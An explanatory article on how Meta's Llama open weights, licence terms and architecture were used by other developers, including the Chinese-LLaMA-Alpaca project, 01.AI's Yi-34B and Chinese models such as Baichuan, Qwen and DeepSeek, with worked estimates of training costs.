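# Meta's Llama weights as a base for other developers' and militaries' models

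## What a release of model weights gives to others

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, programs that can answer questions, translate or write code by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many companies keep such models on their own servers and sell access. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta instead let people download its trained models, and companies, universities and military researchers, some of them in China, built their own models from the downloads. People disagree about how much the downloads helped these developers. To follow the disagreement, it helps to know what a download contains and what it would have cost to do without one.

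### Weights, architecture and recipe

A language model runs text through a long series of matrix multiplications. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token is turned into a list of numbers. The model multiplies these lists by one large table of numbers after another until it has a score for every token that might come next. The numbers in the tables are the weights, or parameters, and they start out random. During training, the developer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. LLaMA-13B, one of the first models Meta released, has about 13 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a 26-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

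The architecture is the design that sets how many tables those numbers fill, how large the tables are, what order they come in, and what operations happen between them. Llama's is a variant of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. In their 2023 paper on LLaMA, Meta's researchers credited their main changes to other models that were already public. A competent programmer can write the architecture in a few hundred lines of code without asking Meta for anything. But until someone trains the resulting network, it is full of random numbers and produces gibberish.

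The training recipe is everything used to turn random weights into useful ones. It includes the text, the filters that remove bad text, the settings of the training run, and the hardware and software that keep thousands of processors working on one job for weeks. Meta released only some of this. The first LLaMA paper listed the sources of the training text and their shares (about two thirds came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). For Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta described the data only in general terms, as a mix from publicly available sources. It did not release the training text itself for any of these models. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes a cluster of up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors and gives some detail about what broke during training. Engineers can learn a lot from that, but they don't get the cluster or the internal software that ran it.

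Somebody who downloaded Llama could run and change the finished model but couldn't repeat the training that produced it. "Open-weight" is therefore a better name for such models than "open source", the term Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has generally used. When Meta addresses whether Llama is open source in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers, it calls the terms a "bespoke commercial license".

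### The cost of starting from nothing

The first and most expensive stage of training is pretraining, in which the model reads a very large body of general text. A rule of thumb from research on scaling language models gives its cost:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weight afterwards takes about four more. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but it comes close for most training runs. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Meta reported.

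Meta trained LLaMA-13B on one trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or 7.8 × 10²² operations, nearly 500 times fewer than for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta put the run at the equivalent of about 135,000 hours on one A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $270,000. This figure excludes failed attempts, salaries, collecting and cleaning the text, and the experiments Meta used to choose its settings, and a newcomer would have had to pay for at least some of these too. Even so, how much a download saves depends heavily on the model. A well-funded laboratory could have paid to train its own LLaMA-13B without much trouble, while very few organisations could have paid to train a Llama 3.1 405B.

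### Building on someone else's weights

A developer who has the weights can use them as a base model and continue training where Meta stopped. Continued pretraining is more training of the same kind on new text, such as text in another language or from a specialist field. The model keeps most of what it already has (grammar, facts, some ability to reason and to write code), though it can lose some of its older skills. Training LLaMA-13B on another 20 billion tokens, 2 percent of what Meta used, would take about 2 percent of the computing time, or some 2,700 hours on one A100 and a little over two weeks on eight. One obvious reason to do this is to improve the model in another language. Meta trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 mainly on English, and its FAQ tells developers not to expect the same performance in other languages, but also that they may adapt the models to languages Meta doesn't officially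 support.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as questions paired with good answers. Meta has done this since Llama 2, and publishes each main model in a pretrained version and a version tuned for conversation. With 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each and three passes through the set, training covers 75 million tokens. For a 13-billion-parameter model, this takes around ten hours on a single A100 by the same arithmetic, less than a ten-thousandth of the GPU time of the original run. In practice it takes longer, since small jobs rarely use the hardware as efficiently, but the order of magnitude is right. The same procedure can also remove refusals that the maker trained into the model, which is one reason a model's behaviour at release is a poor guide to how its derivatives will behave.

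Ordinary fine-tuning has an awkward requirement, however, which is memory. The computer has to hold every weight plus several extra numbers per weight that keep track of how to adjust it, and for a model of this size that usually means about 200 gigabytes, more than any single chip had in 2023. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, gets around this. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables, the adapted model uses

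W + BA

in its place, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Multiplied together, they give a table of the same size as W. In LLaMA-13B a typical W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, which makes 26,214,400 weights. If B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns, the two together have 81,920, or about 0.3 percent of that. The number 8 is the rank, and the developer chooses it. B starts out as all zeros, so that BA is zero too and the model begins exactly where Meta left it.

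A common setup applies this to two tables in each of LLaMA-13B's 40 layers, which makes 80 corrections and 6.6 million trained numbers, about 0.05 percent of the model. The corrections fit in a 13-megabyte file, which is useless without the base model. The developer can also add them permanently into W once training ends. The method saves less arithmetic than memory because every token still has to pass through all 13 billion weights, and the 6 in the compute rule drops only to about 4. A low-rank correction tends to work well for teaching a model a format, a tone or a narrow task, but less well for large amounts of new material, so some developers raise the rank or train all the weights when they want to add a language.

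In distillation, by contrast, the developer trains a separate model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In the simpler version, the student learns from the teacher's written answers. The richer version uses the teacher's scores for every possible next token. If p(x) is the probability that the teacher gives to token x and q(x) is the student's, training reduces the sum over all tokens of p(x) × log(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero only when the two agree completely. The student then learns from each example which other tokens the teacher scored highly, as well as the one it picked. Meta trained Muse Glimmer, a small model from August 2026, largely on such scores from its bigger Muse Spark, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*.

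Anyone who can buy access to a model can attempt the simpler kind of distillation, if the seller permits it or doesn't notice. The richer kind needs the model's full scores, which sellers usually withhold but anyone running a downloaded model can get. Meta says in its FAQ that it can't see the inputs or outputs of a Llama model after someone downloads it, so it can't watch for distillation as a seller can.

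### What Meta allowed

| Release | Date | Parameters, in billions | Pretraining tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 | over 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | over 15 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109, 400 | about 40 and 22 |

The *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, from the South Korean telephone company SK Telecom, lists the first LLaMA as a research-only model closed to commercial use. Researchers had to apply to Meta, which decided case by case. This arrangement lasted about a week, until somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan in early March 2023 and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta could ask websites to take the files down, but it couldn't get them back from the people who already had them. The research-only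 condition still applied in law but stopped hardly anyone in practice.

Meta opened its Llama weights to commercial use, with conditions, when it released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. The best-known condition in Meta's licence text requires a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its discretion. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals and mentioned ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. As worded, the clause counts only that month's users, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million would keep its rights to Llama 2. Meta repeated the clause for later versions and tied it to each version's own release date, as in its licence for Llama 3.2, so a company that had grown past the threshold in the meantime could be refused a licence for the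 next model.

Llama's licence binds every user to a separate Acceptable Use Policy, which contains the ban on military use. The Llama 2 policy prohibits use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. Meta kept the ban in later versions, but in November 2024 it announced an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors. The licences also require users to obey trade-control law.

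Meta also restricted how people could use the models' outputs. The Llama 2 licence forbids using the model or its outputs to "improve any other large language model", with an exception for Llama 2 itself and models derived from it. So a company could fine-tune Llama 2, but it couldn't distil it into a language model of its own. Meta's FAQ describes the old rule more broadly, as a ban on training any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the licence that users agreed to covers only large language models.

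When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it kept its ban on using the model's outputs to improve other language models and added a naming rule. Anyone who used Llama 3 to create or improve an AI model, and then distributed the result, had to begin its name with "Llama 3". Meta made a larger change three months later with Llama 3.1, when it dropped the ban and extended the naming rule to cover the use of outputs. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison from the day after the release, shows both changes. Since then, a developer has been free to use Llama 3.1 405B to generate a training set and train an unrelated model on it, but if the developer distributes that model, its name must start with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same clause. The main new restriction in the later versions applies to individuals and companies based in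 the European Union. From Llama 3.2 on, Meta withheld from them the rights to models that handle images as well as text, though people there may still use products that contain these models.

All these terms work only as far as users respect them or Meta can discover violations and sue. A developer who distributes a product built on Llama must display "Built with Llama", but one who intends to break the licence has good reason to omit the notice, and one who never distributes the model doesn't need to display it. The public record is therefore probably lopsided. It consists mostly of cases in which users named Llama themselves, in a paper or in the notes that came with a model.

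### Meta in 2026

Llama 4 disappointed many users, and in April 2026 Meta replaced the family with a new one, Muse. The first model, Muse Spark, was proprietary, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, and the first, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August with 30 billion parameters. As The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported, Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that has no threshold for large companies and no ban on military use. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg used the release to argue for lower US barriers to open models, so that they could compete better with Chinese ones.

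On 15 October, Meta released a much bigger model, Muse Spark Open. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), this is the downloadable version of Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, but only 42 billion are used for any one token, and the compute rule uses this smaller number. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The terms are tighter than Glimmer's. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model over the internet, but developers may distil smaller models from it, which Meta had forbidden with Llama 2.

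Meta still withholds its strongest model, Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology. He also expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considered foreign adoption a good thing.

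### The substitution claim and the foundation claim

Whether Wang is right to welcome it depends on what those developers would have done otherwise. For any one user, the relevant measure is the time saved, which is how much later the user would have reached some capability without the release. Nobody can observe when that would have happened, and there are two rival claims about it.

The substitution claim is that a release mostly replaces something its users would have made themselves or obtained from somebody else anyway. If that is right, Llama changed which model they started from but made little difference to what they could eventually do or how soon they could do it.

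The foundation claim is that a release lets its users reach a capability sooner than they otherwise would, or one they wouldn't reach at all. The weights themselves can help, and so can the know-how that people gain by working on them and then apply to their own models.

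## Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca: teaching Meta's 2023 model Chinese

One of the earliest Chinese projects built on LLaMA began less than three weeks after Meta announced the model. Its code repository dates from 15 March 2023, according to the *awesome-llama* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. A month later, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) described in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* how they had turned LLaMA into a model that could hold a conversation in Chinese. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Yiming Cui (ymcui) lists an affiliation with a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the speech-technology company iFlytek. The team called the project spare-time work.

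### Why LLaMA was weak in Chinese

Meta trained LLaMA mostly on English. According to *LLaMA Beyond English* (2024), a study of how language models' skills carry over between languages, Meta added limited text in about 20 languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic script. The web pages in the training data presumably contained some Chinese, but Meta did not deliberately include it.

LLaMA's vocabulary was also poorly suited to Chinese. A language model can only read and write tokens from a fixed list, and LLaMA's list had 32,000 entries, fewer than 1,000 of them Chinese characters. Reading a Chinese newspaper takes roughly 3,000 characters. When a character is missing from the list, LLaMA's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) splits it into bytes, the units in which computers store text. Most Chinese characters take three bytes.

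Cui and colleagues give an example sentence of 28 characters, counting punctuation: 人工智能是计算机科学、心理学、哲学等学科融合的交叉学科。 It means roughly that artificial intelligence is a field combining computer science, psychology, philosophy and other disciplines. LLaMA's tokenizer turns it into 35 tokens. Twenty-five of the characters become one token each, and a marker at the start adds another. The other three characters, including the 哲 in 哲学 (philosophy), become three byte tokens each.

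Extra tokens slow the model's writing and use up its context, the amount of text it can consider at once, which was 2,048 tokens for LLaMA. Characters from many scripts also share the same byte tokens. LLaMA had to work out from three such tokens in a row that the text was about philosophy, and it had seen little Chinese from which to learn this.

### Adding 17,953 tokens

The team first trained a tokenizer with a 20,000-token vocabulary on Chinese text and merged it with LLaMA's. About 2,000 of those tokens were already in LLaMA's vocabulary, so the merged vocabulary had 49,953. Many of the added tokens are whole words, so 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) went from four tokens to one, and the example sentence went from 35 to 16. Over longer texts, the team found that the merged tokenizer needed about half as many tokens as the original, so the model could fit about twice as much Chinese into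 its context and write it about twice as fast.

Meta's weights did not cover these tokens, however. LLaMA looks up each incoming token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per token. A second table of the same size, the output head, is used to score possible next tokens. In LLaMA-13B each row has 5,120 numbers. The team added 17,953 rows to the end of each table, about 184 million numbers in all, and kept Meta's rows in their original positions. The new rows still had to be trained, so the tokenizer could split a Chinese sentence efficiently but the model could not yet interpret the new tokens.

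### Continued pretraining on Chinese text

To train the new rows, the team continued pretraining on 20 gigabytes of general Chinese text, the same kind of collection it had used for its earlier Chinese models, which were far smaller than LLaMA. It trained the 7-billion-parameter version in two stages. In the first, it trained only the embedding matrix, to fit the new tokens without changing the rest of Meta's weights. In the second, it trained the input and output vocabulary tables together with low-rank corrections to the attention matrices, which relate each token to the ones before it. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the team skipped the first stage and applied corrections to all the main matrices in each layer.

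LoRA made the project affordable, but even with the rank set at 8 throughout, the team trained far more than the 6.6 million numbers in the LoRA example. It trained 4.1 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model. Judging by the sizes of the tables, that is about 543 million numbers, of which only about 31 million belong to the low-rank corrections. The rest are in the two vocabulary tables, which the team retrained in full, including Meta's original rows.

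The settings for the first 13-billion-parameter model imply at most 8.3 billion tokens of training (7,000 steps of 2,304 passages, each up to 512 tokens), or 0.8 percent of what Meta used. By the compute rule, with a factor of 4 for LoRA, this training would take around 750 hours on one A100 and cost $1,500 at $2 an hour. The real cost may well have been a few times higher. The hardware is slightly unclear, because the first version of the paper lists 48 A100s for this run, while the final version lists the A40, a cheaper Nvidia chip.

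Later "Plus" versions used a larger, 120-gigabyte text collection. *LLaMA Beyond English* puts the project's continued pretraining at 30 billion Chinese tokens, which fits this collection much better than the original one.

### The Alpaca recipe

The resulting base model could continue a Chinese text but had not been trained to answer questions. To train it for that, the team followed a method from Stanford University that was only days old when the project started. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Alpaca* that an academic group needed a strong pretrained model and good examples of instructions with answers to build a good instruction-following model, and that LLaMA met the first need.

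The Stanford researchers who made Alpaca used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate their training examples. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, and prompted the model with some of them to produce more of the same kind. This gave them 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on this set, which took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. Meta had used more than 82,000 A100-hours to train LLaMA-7B itself.

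Five of the Stanford researchers compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and used mostly everyday requests, such as writing an email, so it probably measured tone and format more than knowledge. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named the wrong city as Tanzania's capital. They later took down their public demonstration, citing hosting costs and the shortcomings of their content filters.

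Cui and colleagues used the same approach on a larger scale. They fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model on about 2 million examples and their 13-billion-parameter model on about 3 million. The data included 550,000 translation pairs, 250,000 prompts from a collection of Chinese language tasks, and Stanford's examples in both English and Chinese. The largest part, 1 to 2 million examples, came from ChatGPT, which the team queried through OpenAI's paid interface. Training penalized only errors in the answers. The team called the resulting models Chinese Alpaca.

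This part of the project used the simpler kind of distillation and relied as much on OpenAI as on Meta. Taori and colleagues said they restricted Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

### How much better it got

The first version of the paper claims large improvements over the original LLaMA but gives weak evidence for them. The team wrote 160 prompts for ten kinds of task, had GPT-4 grade the answers and corrected grades that looked wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 71 out of 100 and the 7-billion-parameter model 49, but the results table compares only these two Chinese models and leaves out the original LLaMA. The grading was also lenient in places. The larger model got 8 out of 10 for a conversation in which it placed both Newton and Einstein among the great scientists of the 20th century.

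For later versions, the team used C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions in 52 subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25 percent. The unmodified LLaMA-13B got between 28 and 30 percent on the test questions. The team's own models had these scores, in percent, in 2023:

| Model | Meta's base | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-13B | LLaMA-13B | 27.8 | 33.3 |
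| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B | LLaMA-13B | 41.5 | 39.9 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-33B | LLaMA-33B | 44.9 | 43.5 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | Llama 2 13B | 38.0 | 41.6 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B | Llama 2 13B | 42.6 | 44.0 |

Continued pretraining alone helped only a little. Without worked examples in the prompt, Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-13B did no better than the model Meta had released, and with five examples it gained a few points. Most of the improvement came after instruction fine-tuning, which lifted the 13-billion-parameter model to about 40 percent, slightly above the unmodified LLaMA-65B. Some of that gain probably came from practice with the format, since a model trained on many thousands of task prompts learns to pick one of the options. Even so, the fine-tuned model could do something useful in Chinese that Meta's could not. These scores are low by current standards and weren't especially high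 in 2023 either. The team wrote that it had too little computing power and data to train the models sufficiently.

### A patch in place of a model

LLaMA's research-only licence didn't let the team redistribute Meta's weights, so it published only what it had trained and called this a patch. The download page for one of the models, *Chinese-LLaMA-LoRA-7B*, lists a tokenizer, the LoRA weights and some configuration files. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 543 million trained parameters take up about 1.1 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for the full LLaMA-13B.

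Users had to get LLaMA separately, either from Meta or as a leaked copy. The team supplied a script that enlarged the two vocabulary tables, added the low-rank corrections to Meta's matrices and saved the result as an ordinary model. The team also published checksums, short codes computed from a file, so users could check that they had the right files.

The patch must have mixed Meta's weights with the team's, because the team had retrained both vocabulary tables in full, altering Meta's rows as well as adding new ones. Users who didn't care about the licence could also skip the patching procedure. In *Question regarding lora params*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, someone explains that they had merged the patch with the original weights and posted the complete model, ready for further fine-tuning. The team did tell users not to use the models commercially.

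### What Meta's weights saved the team

Repeating Meta's original training run for LLaMA-13B on 48 A100s would have taken the team nearly four months, even if nothing failed, and about a trillion tokens of text. By the same arithmetic, the team's own additional pretraining would have taken less than a day on those chips. The team complained of too little computing power even for that, so it could not realistically have repeated Meta's run in its spare time.

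Because the team's models had LLaMA's architecture, they could also use software that others had written for LLaMA with almost no extra work. One example is Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop by quantizing them, or storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the 13-billion-parameter model shrinks to 7.8 gigabytes. Cui and colleagues tested the effect of quantization on Chinese text and found almost no loss at 8 bits but a sharp loss at 2 and 3 bits, especially in the smaller models.

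The developers had to supply the Chinese text, the new vocabulary, most of the instruction examples and the skill to combine them. They already had much of this, having made Chinese language models for years and extended a vocabulary for an earlier model of minority languages in China. They knew how to work with language models before Llama, but using it gave them practice with much larger ones.

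The foundation claim holds up fairly well for this team. It had a working Chinese chat model within weeks, for a sum that a university laboratory could afford, and it probably wouldn't have trained a comparable base model itself. It is much less clear that Chinese users as a group got such a model sooner, because other developers released base models trained on far more Chinese text during 2023. The project reached many people. Ecosyste.ms' *chinese-llama-alpaca* lists 18,913 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 1,880 copies of the code as of February 2026, though these numbers measure interest rather than use. The team also published its training scripts, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work in another language had most of what they needed.

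### Later bases

The day after Meta released Llama 2, the team announced a version based on it. The new licence let the team publish complete models instead of patches. Meta had again included very little Chinese, 0.13 percent of the pretraining text by its own count. Even so, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 percent on C-Eval with five worked examples and before any instruction fine-tuning, 8 points more than its predecessor. After fine-tuning, it roughly matched the team's first-generation 33-billion-parameter model. Cui and colleagues kept most of their settings the same, so Meta's extra training probably accounts for much of the gain.

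In January 2024 the team adapted a model from outside the Llama family, Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI had released a month earlier. The team returned to Meta's weights in April, 12 days after Llama 3 was released. By May ymcui had stopped updating the first project's wiki and was sending readers to the Llama 3 version. The team didn't extend the vocabulary of Mixtral or Llama 3. Meta had enlarged Llama 3's vocabulary to 128,000 tokens, which covered Chinese nearly as efficiently as the one the team had built for Llama 2.

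## Yi-34B: Llama's architecture with newly trained weights

Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca's developers said openly that they had trained Meta's weights further. In November 2023, some people began to suspect that Yi-34B, a much stronger Chinese model, had a similar origin and that its maker, 01.AI, had hidden it. Yi-34B has 34 billion parameters and works in Chinese and English. 01.AI was a start-up less than a year old, founded by the investor and technologist Kai-Fu Lee. TechNode reported that a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit had recently valued the company at $1 billion. Yi-34B soon led Hugging Face's ranking of open-weight base models, ahead of Llama 2 70B, which is twice its size.

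### Two renamed tensors

A model's files store each table of weights, or tensor, under a name that software uses to find it when running the model. Soon after Yi-34B's release, a developer with the username ehartford wrote on its Hugging Face page that the model used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed". 01.AI had used the names ln1 and ln2 for the tensors named input_layernorm and post_attention_layernorm in Llama's files. These tensors help rescale the numbers passing through a layer to keep them in a manageable range. Yi-34B has 60 layers, so the two names cover 120 lists of 7,168 numbers each, about 0.0025 percent of the model.

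The complaint was that a lot of software written for Llama didn't work with Yi because two names were different. Someone in the discussion pointed out that exllama, a program for running Llama models, seemed to run Yi after a simple rename. ehartford expected other people to republish the model with Llama's names and asked 01.AI to do it first.

Richard Lin, who ran 01.AI's open-source work, agreed on 14 November. He apologised and said the team had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and forgotten to change them back. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, the company also denied trying to hide the model's source. This is believable, since anyone could read the code that came with the model and see the design despite the two new names. An entrepreneur in Hangzhou made a milder criticism to the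 newspaper, comparing the proper practice to citing a research paper.

Users also argued about the licence. One pointed out that Meta's Llama 2 licence covers code as well as weights. This user argued that if Yi ran on Meta's code, either it was a derivative of Llama and 01.AI had to accept the 700-million-user clause, or it was a separate model and 01.AI had broken the ban on using Llama to improve other models. ehartford replied that the licence applied to the trained weights and not to an architecture that Meta had openly published. Someone who had worked on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to load such models, then wrote that the library's Llama code is not subject to Meta's licence. That answered the question for people who ran Yi with this library, but not for whatever code 01.AI had used in training.

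The story reached a much larger audience on 21 February 2024, when the New York Times published an article on how Chinese companies depend on American AI. The Japan Times (2024) reprinted it the next day. According to the article, some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and the company then "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data". Most readers would take this to mean that 01.AI had started with Meta's weights and trained them further, as the Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team had.

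### Who invented the parts

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that has released several language models, published a rebuttal in March 2024. It argued that the reporters had misread the Hugging Face discussion, and it identified who had invented each main difference between Llama 2 and the original 2017 transformer.

One difference is in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after the attention step has combined information from several tokens. In the original transformer, this block has two tables, one that widens a token's list of numbers and one that narrows it again. Noam Shazeer of Google Brain proposed a version with three tables in 2020, called SwiGLU, and Google used it in its PaLM models. If x is the token's list of numbers, the block computes

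D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where G and U are the widening tables, σ is a smooth curve applied to each number, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The G side works like a set of valves on the U side. D then narrows the result. Developers usually reduce the width from 4 times the length of x to 8/3 times, so that three tables hold as many numbers as two did before (3 × 8/3 = 2 × 4).

Rotary position embeddings encode how far apart two tokens are. In attention, the model compares a list of numbers for the current token, the query, with a list for each earlier token, the key. The rotary method treats these lists as pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the angles are mθ and nθ, so position affects the comparison only through their difference, (m − n)θ. Researchers at Zhuiyi Technology,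 a Chinese company, introduced the method in 2021, so this part of Llama, which 01.AI supposedly took from America, originally came from China. EleutherAI helped to popularise the method in the West.

Pre-normalisation rescales the numbers before each block instead of after it, which makes training more stable. Several groups proposed it, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia. The transformer's inventors had used it but reported it inconsistently.

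Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. Attention runs in many parallel copies, called heads. In the original design, each head has its own keys and values (the information it retrieves from earlier tokens), and the computer must keep them all in memory. Shazeer proposed in 2019 that all heads share one set. Grouped-query attention, which Google researchers published in 2023, is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. Yi-34B has 56 heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so it needs a seventh of the memory that the original design would use for them.

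EleutherAI concluded that Llama 2 gave 01.AI no innovation that was previously inaccessible. Its case is convincing on the origin of the ideas, but it goes too far in claiming that Yi-34B is no more "built on" Llama 2 than on unreleased models such as PaLM. In its technical report, *Yi* (2024), 01.AI acknowledges that its code is based on LLaMA's implementation. It couldn't have copied PaLM's code, because Google had never published it. 01.AI has also thanked the Llama community for reducing the effort of building a model from scratch and for letting it use the same tools.

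01.AI could have built Yi-34B without Llama. The papers describing the architecture's components were public, and in 2022 EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with rotary embeddings, along with its training code. Combining the remaining components and testing them together would probably have taken a capable team weeks rather than years. Getting other developers to support a new design in their software is harder, because it depends on how many of them care about the model. By late 2023, so many tools supported Llama that choosing a different design, or even different tensor names, made a model less useful to others.

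### What 01.AI made itself

01.AI says it trained Yi-34B from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. According to *Yi*, the company started with Common Crawl, sorted the pages by language, and used fixed rules to remove garbled, repetitive or very short text. These rules weren't enough for the Chinese pages, which had a higher share of pornography and gambling, so the team added programs that scored each page on how well a simple language model could predict it, how closely its quality resembled Wikipedia's, whether it was coherent and whether it was safe. The safety filter also targeted political propaganda. The team then grouped the documents by meaning, discarded the poor ones, and removed duplicate documents and passages.

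Training Yi-34B took 6.3 × 10²³ operations by the compute rule (6 × 34 billion parameters × 3.1 trillion tokens). This is eight times as many as LLaMA-13B took and about three quarters as many as Llama 2 70B. If 01.AI used its chips as efficiently as Meta had, training took 1.1 million A100-hours and cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The same calculation gave 750 hours for the first 13-billion-parameter Chinese-LLaMA. 01.AI also wrote software to schedule jobs across several clusters and restart them after failures. Meta's release didn't include such software.

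To make the chat version, 01.AI fine-tuned Yi-34B on fewer than 10,000 conversations, and its engineers checked every one. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team had used about 3 million examples. 01.AI reports that in early tests its dataset gave better results than open datasets of several hundred thousand examples.

The base model scored 81.4 percent on the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, compared with 50.1 for Llama 2 70B and 69.9 for GPT-4. On MMLU, a similar test in English, it scored 76.3 percent and Llama 2 70B scored 69.7. It averaged 32.1 on two programming tests, below Llama 2 70B's 38.4. 01.AI compiled these scores, partly from its own measurements, so small differences may not mean much. But the 31-point lead over Llama 2 70B in Chinese would be hard to explain without a great deal of new Chinese training text.

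The table sizes are better evidence about the weights. Yi-34B's list of numbers for each token has 7,168 entries, compared with 6,656 in LLaMA-33B and 8,192 in Llama 2 70B, so neither model's tables fit into Yi-34B. Yi also has a new vocabulary of 64,000 entries, twice as many as Llama 2's. To start from Meta's weights, 01.AI would have had to cut or pad nearly every table and then train the model further to restore its performance. Developers do sometimes shrink models this way, so the mismatch makes copied weights unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

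Yi-34B and Llama demonstrably share a general design, some code and, since the renaming, a file format that lets the same software run both. Yi-34B's weights, training text, vocabulary and training system appear to be 01.AI's own work. The New York Times was right that some technology came from Llama but misleading about what 01.AI then trained.

### Baichuan, Qwen and DeepSeek

Other Chinese developers followed Llama's design just as closely and were more open about it. In June 2023, the start-up Baichuan wrote in the notes for its first model, Baichuan-7B, that it had "adopted the same model design as LLaMA". The model's parameter count supports this, since 7,000,559,616 is exactly the number LLaMA-7B would have with 64,000 vocabulary entries instead of 32,000.

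A few months later, Alibaba's researchers used similar words about their first Qwen models. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had "adopted the recent open-source approach" of LLaMA. The changes they listed included small added constants, called biases, in the attention tables and higher numerical precision for the rotary angles. They built their vocabulary from one that OpenAI had published, adding Chinese characters and words. In January 2024, DeepSeek also described the detailed design of its first general-purpose model, DeepSeek LLM, as largely following LLaMA's. DeepSeek trained that model's weights itself, though a year later it used Llama's weights for some other models.

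| Model | Pretraining tokens, in trillions | Vocabulary | Main departures from the first LLaMA design |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 1.0 | 32,000 | none |
| Baichuan-7B | 1.2 | 64,000 | vocabulary |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 2.6 | 125,696 | different position method, rescaled output head |
| Qwen-14B | 3.0 | about 152,000 | biases in attention |
| Yi-34B | 3.1 | 64,000 | grouped-query attention |

Baichuan gave Llama less credit for the design of its own second-generation models. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the architecture as "the prevailing Transformer" with several modifications, although the 7-billion-parameter version has the same number of layers and the same table widths as LLaMA-7B. The paper does praise the openness of LLaMA and other public models for accelerating research. This is testimony for the foundation claim from a developer that trained its own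 weights, but it is a general remark in an introduction, with no estimate of the time saved.

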